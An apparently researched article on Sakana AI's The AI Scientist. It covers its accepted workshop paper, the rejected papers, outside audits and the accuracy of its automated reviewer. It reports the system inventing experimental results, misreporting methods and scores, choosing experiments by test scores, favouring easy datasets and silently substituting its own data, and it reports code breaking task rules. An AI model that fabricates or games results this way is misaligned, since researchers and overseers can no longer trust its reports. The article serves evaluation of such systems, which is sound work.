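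Yamada and colleagues write that they could have avoided the final selection by sending every manuscript to peer review. With five runs for each of 40 ideas, they would have submitted 200 manuscripts to a workshop that had 40 other submissions. In practice somebody has to choose, and choosing well takes expertise. The abstract of the developers' workshop talk, *The AI Scientist-v2*, describes verifying the system's output as time-intensive.

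Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told TechCrunch that the result was "a bit misleading" because people had picked the papers they thought might get in. He took it as evidence that humans and AI can be effective together, not that AI alone can advance science. His description of the whole process is fair. Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* describes the paper as written "without human involvement", which is true of the text, but people chose it for submission.

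### The penalty that did not help

The successful paper, *Compositional Regularization: Unexpected Obstacles in Enhancing Neural Network Generalization*, concerns the ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts. A person who knows the words "jump" and "twice" can follow the instruction "jump twice" without having heard it before, but neural networks often fail at such tasks.

The system proposed to encourage this ability with a penalty during training, a technique known as regularisation. It used an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates an internal record called the hidden state. The paper defines the penalty as

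$$L_{\text{comp}}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\lVert h_{t+1}-h_t\rVert^2,$$

where $T$ is the number of symbols and $h_t$ is the hidden state after symbol $t$. The penalty is large when the hidden state changes a lot from one symbol to the next. Training minimises the prediction error plus $\lambda L_{\text{comp}}$, where the number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The idea was that smaller changes would lead the network to build up the meaning of an expression piece by piece.

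The network had to work out arithmetic expressions such as 3+4 and 7\*2. It answered with a decimal number, which counted as correct if it was within 0.5 of the true value. Without the penalty, the network got about 84 per cent of the test expressions right. A stronger penalty made the changes smaller, but it did not raise accuracy and sometimes lowered it. Expressions drawn from a larger set of operators were harder with or without the penalty. The paper concludes that a penalty of this kind may not be enough to make networks generalise to new combinations.

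The table compares the system's original proposal with the experiments it carried out:

| Planned | Carried out |
|---|---|
| Add the penalty to standard networks that turn one sequence into another, with attention | Added it to a small LSTM that outputs a single number; tried attention in an appendix |
| Test on SCAN and COGS, artificial datasets made for studying new combinations | Tested on arithmetic expressions generated by the system's own code |
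| Test on machine translation and on turning questions into database queries | Not done |
| Visualise the network's internal representations and measure how compositional they are | Tracked only the size of the penalty |
| Vary the strength of the penalty | Done |
| Compare with rival approaches, such as meta-learning and specialised architectures | Compared the LSTM only with a simpler network and a version with attention |

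Dropping translation made the work less ambitious, which is forgivable in a four-page workshop paper. Replacing SCAN and COGS did more damage, because both datasets come with splits that keep certain combinations out of the training data. Without them, the system had to make its own split and got it wrong.

The paper tracks only the penalty and treats a lower penalty as a sign that the network's representations have become more compositional. The developers called this "a stretch" in a margin note, because the system never showed that the two go together.

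### What the reviewers saw

The three reviewers gave the paper scores of 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 put it in about the top 45 per cent of submissions, or roughly 19th of 43. The workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions, or about 30 papers, so the result was not borderline. Sakana AI says the paper scored higher than 55 per cent of the human-written papers.

According to Yamada and colleagues, all the reviewers valued the clear account of why the penalty had not worked. The reviewer who gave the 7 also praised the baseline and the ablations, and thought the finding that additional operators were a bottleneck was important. One of the reviewers who gave a 6 called the paper a great contribution to the workshop's theme, but reported a confidence of 2 out of 5, which on the workshop's scale means the reviewer quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper. The third reviewer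 did not answer the developers' request to publish the review.

The reviewers also had reasonable criticisms. They wanted a better explanation of why smaller changes in the hidden state should help, and tests on other kinds of network and on data other than artificial arithmetic.

The reviewer who gave the 7 wondered whether transformers would do better because of their attention mechanism, which lets a network draw on any part of its input directly. The system had tried adding attention to the LSTM. A figure in the appendix shows that this version got every test expression right, far more than the plain LSTM. But the text and the caption describe the two versions as similar, and the paper concludes that attention does not solve the problem. ICBINB did not require reviewers to read appendices, so they could easily have missed the contradiction.

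The developers repeated this experiment. With numbers from 1 to 9, the network with attention got 100 per cent right and the plain LSTM got 85 per cent. With numbers from 10 to 19, the scores fell to 56 per cent with attention and 0 per cent without. The developers concluded that the original task had been too easy for the network with attention. The perfect score is therefore weaker evidence for attention, but that doesn't excuse the description of the figure.

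### Test questions from the training data

The paper describes the test set as 200 expressions that the network had not seen in training, but the developers found that the code did nothing to ensure this. For each example, the program picks two digits from 1 to 9 and an operator at random. This allows only 81 expressions per operator, or 162 with addition and multiplication, yet the training set contains 1,000 examples. The developers generated the data ten times with these two operators and reported that on average about 57 per cent of the test set overlapped with the training set.

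The code they printed implies an even larger overlap. The chance that a particular expression is absent from 1,000 random training examples is

$$\left(\frac{161}{162}\right)^{1000}\approx 0.002,$$

so about 99.8 per cent of the test examples should also appear in the training data. With all four operators there are 324 possible expressions, and the share is still about 95 per cent. The developers probably counted each repeated expression only once. A test set of 200 random examples contains about 115 different expressions, and 115 is about 57 per cent of 200.

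If the other experiments used the same function, the system hardly tested its hypothesis, because it measured how well the network had learned expressions from its training data, not how well the network handled new combinations. In that case, an accuracy of 84 per cent means that the network got about one in six of these expressions wrong even after training on them.

A careful reader could have suspected from the text that the training data contained repeats. The paper's two examples each add two single-digit numbers. Even with four operators and the digit 0 included, only 400 expressions of that length are possible, too few for 1,000 training examples without repeats. The paper also mentions nested expressions, which would allow many more, but the developers found none in the data.

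### A penalty in the wrong place

The code also applies the penalty to the LSTM's input embeddings rather than to its hidden state. These embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent each symbol before the LSTM processes it, so the penalty does not directly limit how the hidden state changes as the LSTM reads. In the expression 3+4, the penalty pulls the embedding of "3" towards that of "+", and that of "+" towards that of "4". Over many expressions, this draws the embeddings of all the symbols closer together, which could make it harder for the network to tell the symbols apart.

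Yamada and colleagues treat this mainly as confusing terminology, because embeddings are technically a hidden layer too, and advise replacing $h_t$ in the equation with $e_t$. But the reviewers were judging a method that the system had not tested. The one who gave the 7 summarised it as "squeezing" the hidden state, and the others also discussed changes in hidden states. The dual-scale diffusion paper of 2024 had a similar fault, since its text described an input that the code never passed on.

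The developers found many smaller errors. The system cited a 2016 textbook for the LSTM instead of the 1997 paper by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber that introduced it, a mistake Sakana AI called embarrassing. It listed a dropout rate of 0.2 where the code used 0.3, and penalty strengths of 0.3 and 0.7 where the code used 0.01. It wrote that larger embeddings did not consistently help, although the figure showed accuracy rising and then levelling off. One caption described results for several dropout rates, but the figure showed only the best configuration.

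The developers still called the paper technically sound. They gave it 5 out of 10 by workshop standards, a borderline accept, and 4 by the standards of the main conference. Every workshop reviewer gave it a higher score, but even a 5 seems generous because most of the experiment's test set came from its training data.

### Why a negative result is easier to get wrong

Mike Cook, an AI researcher at King's College London, questioned how demanding the review had been. He told TechCrunch that junior researchers often review for workshops like this one, and he pointed to its focus on negative results. Sakana AI had already argued that science suffers when researchers publish only their successes, and said it had chosen the workshop for its broad scope.

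Sakana AI is right that negative results deserve publication, but faulty experiments also tend to produce them. If a program applies a penalty in the wrong place, or tests a network on examples from its training data, the new method will probably make no difference. Reviewers are less likely to suspect a mistake when a paper reports that an idea did not work than when it reports a large improvement, especially at a workshop that asks for negative results. Readers can learn from a negative result only if they know the experiment could have detected a benefit, and this one probably could not.

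### The two rejected papers

Yamada and colleagues published the scores of all three papers on GitHub:

| Subject | Scores | Average | Developers' workshop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularisation | 6, 7, 6 | 6.33 | 5 |
| Pest detection | 3, 7, 4 | 4.67 | 3 |
| Label noise and calibration | 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 | 3 |

The label noise paper asks how wrong labels in the training data affect a network's calibration, the match between its confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated network is right about 80 per cent of the time when it is 80 per cent confident. The system sorted predictions into 15 groups by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error,

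$$\sum_{b=1}^{15}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert a_b-c_b\rvert,$$

where $n_b$ of the $n$ predictions fall into group $b$, $a_b$ is the group's accuracy and $c_b$ is its average confidence. The developers checked this part of the code against a standard software library and found it correct.

The write-up was much worse. It put the highest calibration error at 0.35, where the figure showed 0.23 or 0.24, and the initial accuracy at 85 per cent, where the figure showed 75. According to the text, training ran for 100 passes through the data, but the code made only 20 or 30.

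The most serious fault was an invented finding about temperature scaling, a method that adjusts a network's confidence after training. According to the paper, this brought a small improvement, but the developers found that the code defined the method and never used it. The writing model had received the plans and code along with the results, and the developers think it mistook a planned experiment for a completed one. Once again, an instruction did not prevent a false result. The prompt had told the model to represent the results accurately and not to make up details.

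Both published reviews of this paper are harsh. One reviewer called it an unfinished draft, citing the missing references and unreadable figures, and complained that the effect of temperature scaling was unclear. The temperature scaling experiment never took place, but the reviewer could not have known this from the text.

The pest detection paper trained an existing image-recognition network on photographs of crops and tested it on versions altered by changes such as blurring or different brightness. The system invented an "Environmental Robustness Score", the accuracy on altered images divided by the accuracy on normal ones. The system also claimed to have studied "multi-dataset training", which normally means training one network on several collections of data. But it trained separate networks on satellite pictures, medical images and pictures of everyday objects, which have little to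 do with crop pests.

An earlier version of the code had implemented the multi-dataset training properly, along with a technique for adapting a network to a new kind of image, but it crashed. The tree search favours code that runs, so it went on with a simpler version that did not match the idea, while the text still described the more ambitious one. The developers believe that the system would probably have chosen the better design if the code had worked.

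The paper also reported a dataset of 25,126 images, but the network trained on a subset drawn from only about 2,500. This error stems from the developers' decision to cut the dataset to a tenth of its size.

The reviewers disagreed widely about the pest paper. One gave it a 7, accepted the multi-dataset training without question, and asked mainly for more references. Another gave it a 3 and pointed out that the datasets had different numbers of classes, which made it unclear how the training could have worked, and that the system had tested nothing in a real agricultural setting. If two reviewers had been as generous as the first, the paper might have passed with the same flaws.

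In March, Sakana AI wrote that all three papers might qualify for a workshop. In the April preprint, Yamada and colleagues judged only the successful paper good enough, which fits their own scores better.

### What one success in three can tell

Three papers are too few to estimate a success rate. If each submission has the same independent chance of passing, one success in three gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for that chance of about 1 to 91 per cent.

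It doesn't show that the papers were worse than the workshop's usual submissions either. At an acceptance rate of 70 per cent, the chance that three ordinary papers yield at most one acceptance is

$$0.3^3+3\times0.7\times0.3^2=0.216,$$

or about 22 per cent. That is well within the range of ordinary bad luck, although the reviews and the developers' own inspection give better reasons to think the two rejected papers were poor.

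Submitting three papers also made at least one acceptance more likely. If each chosen paper had only a 20 per cent chance of passing, the chance of at least one acceptance would have been 49 per cent. If each had a 10 per cent chance, it would have been 27 per cent.

### Claims to be first

Sakana AI announced that, to its knowledge, this was the first fully AI-generated paper to pass the same peer review as human work. Another company, the Autoscience Institute, had already made a similar claim about its system, Carl. On 3 March 2025, AI News' *Autoscience Carl* (2025) reported that ICLR's Tiny Papers track had accepted papers by Carl, and called it the first AI system to write papers that passed double-blind review. *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically peer-reviewed paper* (Buntz, 2025) reported that ICLR workshops had accepted three of Autoscience's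 four submissions. A third company, Intology, also said workshops had accepted its system's work.

Sakana AI argued that a rival group's Tiny Papers submissions were only partly machine-written. It did not name the group, but the submissions fit the description of Carl's. According to the company, the group had acknowledged that people wrote the related work section, polished the language and corrected citations and formatting. The track also aimed to be inclusive, and accepted the papers although their reviewers had on average recommended rejection. Sakana AI is a competitor, but its account refers to the group's own technical report and published reviews. Yamada and colleagues also describe both Carl and Intology's system as involving some human oversight.

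Whether Sakana AI was first therefore depends on the exact claim. Autoscience announced its accepted AI-written papers earlier, and they received formal acceptances, which Sakana AI's paper never did. Sakana AI has a good case for the narrower claim that its paper was the first to earn passing scores without human editing of the text. Both companies still claim to have been first. In R&D World's article on its 2026 funding, *Autoscience raises $14M seed round to scale its autonomous AI research lab*, Autoscience describes Carl as the first AI system to produce peer-reviewed research.

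Unlike Sakana AI, Intology and Autoscience did not inform ICLR's leaders beforehand or obtain the reviewers' consent, an ICLR spokesperson confirmed to TechCrunch. Several academics accused the two companies of co-opting peer review for publicity. Autoscience later withdrew Carl's workshop papers, according to ChadGPT's *Meet Carl*, a blog post based on the AI News article.

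## Outside tests of the 2025 version

The developers chose which of the 2025 version's papers to submit to the workshop. Outsiders have since run the system on tasks of their own, without that filter. At Carnegie Mellon University, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for four faults that can make a result seem better than it is:

- testing a method on easy datasets
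- letting information from the test data into the training
- reporting only the measures that flatter the method
- running many experiments and picking the one with the best test score

The testers kept the system's default models except the one that writes code, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had deprecated that model in August 2025, so the testers used OpenAI's o3-mini instead.

### An invented task

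A language model's training data may include any public dataset and its answers, so Luo and colleagues invented a task called Symbolic Pattern Reasoning. Each example is a row of symbols in four shapes and four colours, and a hidden rule labels it "accept" or "reject". A rule combines several conditions, such as "exactly three triangles", "the fourth symbol is red" and "an even number of squares", and accepts a row only if it meets all of them. The system had to develop a program that learns to predict the labels from examples. Because the researchers had written the rules and labels themselves, they knew what results to expect from a properly run experiment.

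### Easier datasets

To test how the system chose data, they prepared 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them random five-letter names and shuffled their order. The system had to choose four. They also gave it the best accuracy so far on each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones.

The researchers generated 1,000 research ideas without running the experiments. The prompt asked for the datasets to use, but only 350 ideas named them. Of the dataset choices in these ideas, 47.1 per cent fell in the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with the 20 per cent expected from an even spread. In another 1,000 ideas, generated without the earlier scores, 18.0 per cent of the choices fell in the easiest level.

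The earlier scores evidently caused the preference, but the reason is less clear. A high score marks a dataset as easy but also leaves little room for improvement, so a system selecting datasets to make its results look good would not obviously choose that one. Whatever the reason, results on easy data are little evidence of how a method performs on hard data.

### Scores above the ceiling

To detect leaks, Luo and colleagues randomly flipped the labels of 20 or 30 per cent of the test examples. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would get the flipped examples wrong and score 80 or 70 per cent. A much higher score would suggest that the program had access to the test labels.

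In 15 of 20 runs, the reported score was at or just below this ceiling, ranging from 77.3 to 79.9 per cent with the lower noise level and from 67.5 to 70.0 per cent with the higher. The system could therefore usually solve the task. In the other five runs, it reported 80.3 per cent once, 97.5 per cent once and 100 per cent three times.

The researchers found no sign that the system had trained on test labels. In these five runs, it had used only part of the data or generated its own, although it had a script for loading the full dataset. Newly generated data would have no flipped labels, which would explain the perfect scores. Some of the finished papers did not disclose the change of data, so a reader would assume that 100 per cent was the result on the original benchmark. The successful workshop paper, which had a 57 per cent overlap between test and training data, also relied on data the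 system had generated.

### Ignored measures

To test for selective reporting, the researchers defined two equally reasonable measures. Shape-weighted accuracy gives more weight to rows with more kinds of shape:

$$\frac{\sum_i C_i\,\mathbb{I}(y_i=\hat y_i)}{\sum_i C_i},$$

where $C_i$ is the number of different shapes in row $i$, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the predicted label $\hat y_i$ matches the label $y_i$ and 0 otherwise. Colour-weighted accuracy does the same with colours. The researchers then mislabelled some test rows that contained all four shapes, which lowers the shape-weighted score more than the other one. In other runs they did this with colours. A system that wanted to impress could report only the higher score.

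The 2025 version didn't do this. It reported both measures in 22 of 40 runs and only the shape-weighted one in two, where the shape-weighted score was the worse of the two. In the remaining 16 runs it reported neither and used alternatives such as the training loss, which doesn't measure performance on new examples. The prompt may be partly responsible, since it asked for "metrics like" these two, but it also required test results on the measures provided.

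### Choosing by test score

The most serious fault was in how the system picks its best experiment. Suppose five programs answer "accept" or "reject" by tossing a coin. Each has a true accuracy of 50 per cent, but on 100 validation examples and 100 test examples they might score as follows:

| Program | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 52% | 48% |
| B | 49% | 53% |
| C | 51% | 50% |
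| D | 47% | 57% |
| E | 50% | 46% |

A researcher who chooses by validation accuracy picks A and reports a test accuracy of 48 per cent, which correctly suggests that the program is useless. One who chooses by test accuracy picks D and reports 57 per cent, but D is no better than the others and would get about half of 100 new examples right. A larger test set shrinks the error. The best of 20 such programs averages about 59 per cent on 100 examples, but about 51 per cent on 10,000.

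Luo and colleagues tested which score the system relies on when it chooses among experiments. From each of 20 projects, they took five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the order of the test scores and left the training and validation scores unchanged, so the experiment that had ranked best now had the worst test score. The system chose from each set ten times with the original scores and ten times with the altered ones, making 200 choices under each condition.

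With the original scores, it picked the top-ranked experiment 82 per cent of the time and never picked the bottom-ranked one. With the test scores reversed, it picked the experiment with the worst training and validation results 49 per cent of the time and the one with the best results 31.5 per cent of the time.

The selection step can therefore see the test scores and relies on them heavily. In an ordinary run, the same experiment usually has the best validation and test scores, so this result does not measure how much the fault inflates a typical paper's results. The 2025 version's repeated runs with new random seeds only partly correct for the fault, because they use the same test examples. Withholding the test scores until the system has chosen an experiment would solve the problem.

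### Paper, logs and code

The researchers also tested whether a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could audit projects for such faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects from the 2025 version and another system, Agent Laboratory, half with the fault and half without. With only the paper, the model was right 51.4 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74 per cent of the time. For data leaks, accuracy rose from 45.5 to 80 per cent.

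Part of that gain may come from how the researchers built the test. The systems had produced few or no leaks, so the researchers planted them by changing the code and the logs. They don't mention changing the papers. If they didn't, the text contained no trace of the leaks, but the same is true when a system introduces a leak without detecting it.

Even with access to all the material, the auditor wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the sound projects, while catching 78 per cent of the faulty ones. If only one project in ten had a fault, fewer than a quarter of the auditor's warnings would be correct. The warnings can help a person decide what to check, but an editor could not reject papers on that basis alone. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every machine-generated paper.

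### The two versions compared

*Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (Ravideshik and Kejriwal, 2026) tested both versions of The AI Scientist and two other systems on the same 15 research proposals, which came from FARS, a commercial automated research system. Both versions of The AI Scientist used GPT-4o. Three newer models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, scored the papers from 1 to 5.

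Only GPT-5.4 rated the 2024 version higher, and only slightly, with an average of 1.87 against 1.67 for the 2025 version. Gemini and Claude gave all 30 papers a 1. GPT-5.4 scored the 2024 version higher on four proposals, lower on one and the same on ten. If the versions were equally good, the five proposals with different scores would split at least this unevenly 38 per cent of the time.

The 2025 version's extra searching did not produce better papers in this test, which fits the developers' warning that the newer version does not necessarily write better ones. Its papers cost 26 dollars and took 88 minutes each, compared with 16 dollars and 72 minutes for the 2024 version.

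However, each version produced three papers per proposal, and the reviewers read a single paper that a language model had merged from the three. Some of the faults may come from the merging. The 2024 version also needs a code template, and Ravideshik and Kejriwal say only that they prepared code "as needed", so that version may have started with more help.

FARS's own papers averaged between 2.1 and 2.5, but FARS had also written the proposals. One proposal, about judging programs that carry out tasks on the web, was to have the same judge assess a program's record twice, with and without the program's stated reasoning. The reviewers found that FARS had turned this into a concrete procedure, while the papers from both versions of The AI Scientist lacked experimental details and a clear description of the method.

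### Verdicts by language models

A language model can cheaply check hundreds of papers for a missing description of the method, but it cannot determine from the text alone whether the experiments took place. The language models that reviewed papers in this comparison received only the papers, and no person scored the same papers as a check.

Ravideshik and Kejriwal argue that the scores are reliable because Gemini and Claude agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.907 across all 75 papers. Most of that agreement must come from separating FARS's papers from the rest. Two reviewers who give every paper by The AI Scientist the lowest possible score agree perfectly on those papers, but their scores don't show which ones are better. GPT-5.4's scores correlated only weakly with Gemini's and Claude's, at about 0.32 for each.

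The choice of reviewer can even reverse a ranking. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested the 2025 version on ten research themes from ICLR 2025 workshops, with a single attempt at each and o4-mini as the language model. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its papers well above those of a simpler agent built by the researchers (an average of 5.0 out of 10 against 2.2), but Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored them well below (3.5 against 5.7). The AI Scientist's combined average of 4.25 hides this disagreement, although both reviewers scored it below 6, the researchers' threshold for acceptance.

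In *MLReplicate* (2026), Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues in Hannover compared automated reviews with human ones. They turned eight award-winning papers from a 2025 conference into research tasks for six systems, including the 2025 version, which ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o3-mini. Automated reviewers accepted 10 of the 37 resulting papers, none of them by the 2025 version.

Human experts then read the ten accepted papers. Their overall ratings had a correlation of only 0.29 with the automated ones, too weak to distinguish from chance in so small a sample. The correlation was higher for soundness (0.77) and for the importance of the contribution (0.84). The experts read none of the 2025 version's papers, so nobody checked whether the automated reviewers were right to reject them. Two of the eight tasks were also poorly suited to a system designed to run experiments, because they came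 from position papers, which argue for a view.

### Papers that do not match the experiments

Chen and colleagues also checked their ten papers for invented content. Two language models searched for results from experiments that never took place, methods that the code did not contain, wrong citations and faulty mathematics. People then verified the evidence. Almost all the papers contained both invented results and methods that were missing from the code.

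These errors are stronger evidence than the scores because people confirmed them. The people checked only what the models had flagged, so the papers may contain more errors. The temperature scaling in one of the rejected workshop papers was an earlier invented result.

A team at Google Cloud (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reran the code to see whether it produced the reported numbers. *ScientistOne*, their paper, presents a rival system, so they had an interest in finding faults, but people manually confirmed every error they reported in the scores. They ran the 2025 version with Gemini 3.1 Pro, three times on each of five problems in computer systems, such as reducing the cost of copying data between cloud providers. They made up to three attempts at a run when there were technical crashes, and every run produced a paper. In the Siegen test of the 2024 version, 42 per cent of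 the experiments had failed.

The team left out one problem because its score depends on the speed of the computer. Of the remaining 12 papers, only five reported a score that the submitted code could reproduce. In four of the seven failures, the paper had taken its number from a different experiment. For example, one paper reported 25.39, which came from an ablation, for a program that scored 22.79.

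The system's design leads to this mistake, because the writing model works from summaries of all four stages and can mix up their results. Mix-ups can also lower the reported score, as in another paper that understated its score by 4.7 per cent. In two more failures, the code tuned its settings only under certain conditions, which did not hold when the team reran it. The last paper reported a different measure from the one the task used.

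Meng and colleagues also found that only five of 15 papers described their code correctly and that ten of 15 programs broke the rules of the task, but these figures are much less reliable. The 2025 version is designed to train neural networks, so the team had to rewrite its instructions for every stage. They also gave it starting code that called the official scoring program, and it copied that call to tune its own solutions. The files the team compared with the papers contained this tuning code as well as the solution. The team advises against using either figure to compare the 2025 version with other systems.

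When the team reran the best of the three programs for each problem, these programs beat the published human results on four of the five problems and fell about 0.1 per cent short on the fifth. On three of those four, every run had broken the rules, but rival systems that followed the rules did about as well. An automated reviewer still rejected all 15 papers, giving them 3.1 out of 4 for clarity but only 1.5 for soundness.

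### Where the studies agree and conflict

| Study | Models running the 2025 version | Material | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Default models, with o3-mini for code | 2,000 ideas, 60 runs, 400 choices between experiments | Relies heavily on test scores when choosing experiments |
| Chen and colleagues | o4-mini | 10 papers | Invented results in almost all papers; average score 4.25 out of 10 |
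| Gaddipati and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini | 8 tasks | No paper accepted |
| Meng and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 papers | 5 of 12 scores reproduced; no paper accepted |
| Ravideshik and Kejriwal | GPT-4o | 15 merged papers | Lowest possible score from two of three reviewers |

In all four studies that had language models review the papers, the typical paper fell short of acceptance. All three teams that looked at code or logs found papers that misreported the work behind them.

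Chen and colleagues found invented results in almost every paper, while Meng and colleagues traced all the wrong scores they found to more specific mistakes. The tasks probably explain some of this difference. Meng's team supplied a program that measured success, whereas Chen's supplied only a workshop theme and left the system to devise its own experiments. All 159 references in Meng's sample existed, but Chen's team found some incorrect citations, a category that includes errors in references to real papers.

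The studies also differ on the quality of the writing. Gaddipati and colleagues blame the rejections mainly on poor writing, but in Meng's study clarity was the papers' best feature. Gemini 3.1 Pro is much newer than the models used in Hannover and may write better.

None of the five teams used the combination of o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 described in *Nature*. A newer model alone may not fix the faults caused by the system's design, since the wrong scores in Meng's study appeared with the newest model any of the five teams used. But a newer model could greatly affect whether papers describe their code correctly. In tests of other research agents, *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports mismatches between papers and code in 0 to 84 per cent of checks, depending on the agent.

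## The Automated Reviewer, from 2024 to 2026

The developers built their own language-model judge in 2024 because the system wrote papers faster than people could review them. The twelve runs with the 2024 version produced 290 papers, which would have required 870 reviews with three human reviewers per paper. A machine review cost 25 to 50 cents. For the *Nature* paper, the developers also needed scores to compare many language models and computing budgets.

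### Five reviews and a decision

The Automated Reviewer gives a language model the paper, the NeurIPS guidelines and a form to fill in. The model returns a summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions, scores and a recommendation to accept or reject. The program collects five independent reviews. The model then acts as area chair, reads all five and writes a joint review with a final decision.

In the 2024 version, GPT-4o reviewed papers from the text of the PDF alone, without the figures. Its prompt contained one example review, and it revised each of its own reviews over five rounds. Lu and colleagues found that the example and the revisions each raised accuracy by about two percentage points. Combining five reviews made the verdicts more consistent but hardly more accurate.

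GPT-4o rejected nearly every paper when it made the decision itself, including 76 per cent of those ICLR had accepted. Lu and colleagues therefore ignored its recommendation and counted any score of 6 or more as an acceptance. In the small test in Siegen, the reviewer rejected nine out of ten papers, which is consistent with the model's unadjusted decisions.

The published version uses OpenAI's o4-mini and relies on the area chair's decision. The *Nature* paper's list of contributions credits Shengran Hu with adding feedback from a vision model.

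### How to count the mistakes

Suppose a conference accepts 5 of 20 papers, and a program accepts 4 of those 5 but also 6 of the 15 that the conference rejected. The program's false negative rate is 1/5, or 20 per cent, and its false positive rate is 6/15, or 40 per cent. Thirteen of its 20 decisions match the conference's, so its accuracy is 65 per cent.

A program that rejected all 20 papers would be 75 per cent accurate but useless. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging two figures: the percentage of accepted papers the program classifies correctly and the percentage of rejected papers it classifies correctly. The first program gets 80 per cent of the accepted papers and 60 per cent of the rejected ones right, so its balanced accuracy is 70 per cent. Rejecting every paper gives 50 per cent, the same as tossing a coin.

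The F1 score ignores correct rejections. It is

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of papers that both the program and the conference accepted, $FP$ the number that only the program accepted, and $FN$ the number that only the conference accepted. In the example it is 8/15, or 0.53. A program that rejects everything scores 0.

All these measures take the conference's decision as correct, so a program that rejected an accepted paper because it spotted a fatal flaw would score lower.

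### Two committees for the same paper

The human figures come from the 2021 experiment in which two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers. The organisers, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), describe it in a post, *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*. They assigned each randomly chosen paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, split into two committees. Neither committee knew of the other. Each paper's authors learned of the experiment just before they received the reviews, and had to answer each committee separately.

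Of the 882 papers still under review at that point, the committees disagreed on 203, or 23 per cent. If both had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on about 35 per cent. When the organisers later asked the area chairs about the disputed papers, the area chairs called the paper borderline in 48 per cent of their answers. In other cases one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

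Authors withdrew 118 of the papers after seeing the reviews. The remaining 764 divide as follows:

| | Committee B accepted | Committee B rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee A accepted | 99 | 107 |
| Committee A rejected | 96 | 462 |

If committee A's decisions count as correct, committee B has a false negative rate of 107/206, or 0.52, and a false positive rate of 96/558, or 0.17. Its F1 score is 198/401, or 0.49, and its accuracy is 0.73. Lu and colleagues use these figures. The organisers count the withdrawn papers as rejected by both committees, which raises agreement from 73 to 77 per cent.

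The "human reviewer" in the comparison is therefore a whole committee, which could also read the authors' replies, and this is a harder standard than a single reviewer. But the experiment may overstate how much committees disagree, because some authors put more effort into answering the committee that seemed more favourable. For 50 papers, they commented only on the copy with the higher score.

### The results

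For the 2024 version, Lu and colleagues used 500 papers submitted to ICLR in 2022. In the table, "Own decision" means the model's recommendation, and a number means the lowest score that counted as an acceptance.

| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy | F1 | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee (NeurIPS 2021) | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
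| Reject everything | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, own decision | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 8 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o mini, own decision | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o mini, 6 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, own decision | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, 6 (the build they used) | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.39 |

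Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted almost every paper, and GPT-4o mini almost none. The choice of model and threshold largely determines how many papers pass.

For the published build, Lu and colleagues used 1,000 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2024 and a separate set from 2025:

| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy | F1 | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee (NeurIPS 2021) | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
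| Reject everything, 2017–2024 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Reject everything, 2025 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Automated Reviewer, 2025 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.17 |

### Is it as good as a human committee?

The Automated Reviewer is about as accurate as the human committee, measured by balanced accuracy. The 2024 version scored 0.65, and the published version scored 0.69 on one set of papers and 0.66 on the other, compared with 0.66 for the committee. Lu and colleagues found no significant difference between the published version and the committee on either set. With samples of this size, though, the reviewer's true balanced accuracy on the 2025 papers could be about five percentage points higher or lower than the committee's.

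The published reviewer and the human committee make different kinds of mistakes. The human committee rejected about half of the papers that the other committee accepted, but accepted only 17 per cent of those the other rejected. The published reviewer misses few good papers but accepts 45 to 52 per cent of the rejected ones, up from 31 per cent for the 2024 build. The test papers changed along with the model, so some of this increase may come from the papers. Balanced accuracy hardly changed, even though the balance between the two kinds of error shifted a lot.

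On the 2025 papers, the Automated Reviewer would accept about 66 per cent of submissions, whereas ICLR accepted only 44 per cent of that set. About 44 per cent of the papers the reviewer accepted would be ICLR rejections. A committee with the human error rates would accept far fewer papers, and only 31 per cent of those would be ICLR rejections.

### Why the F1 scores are not comparable

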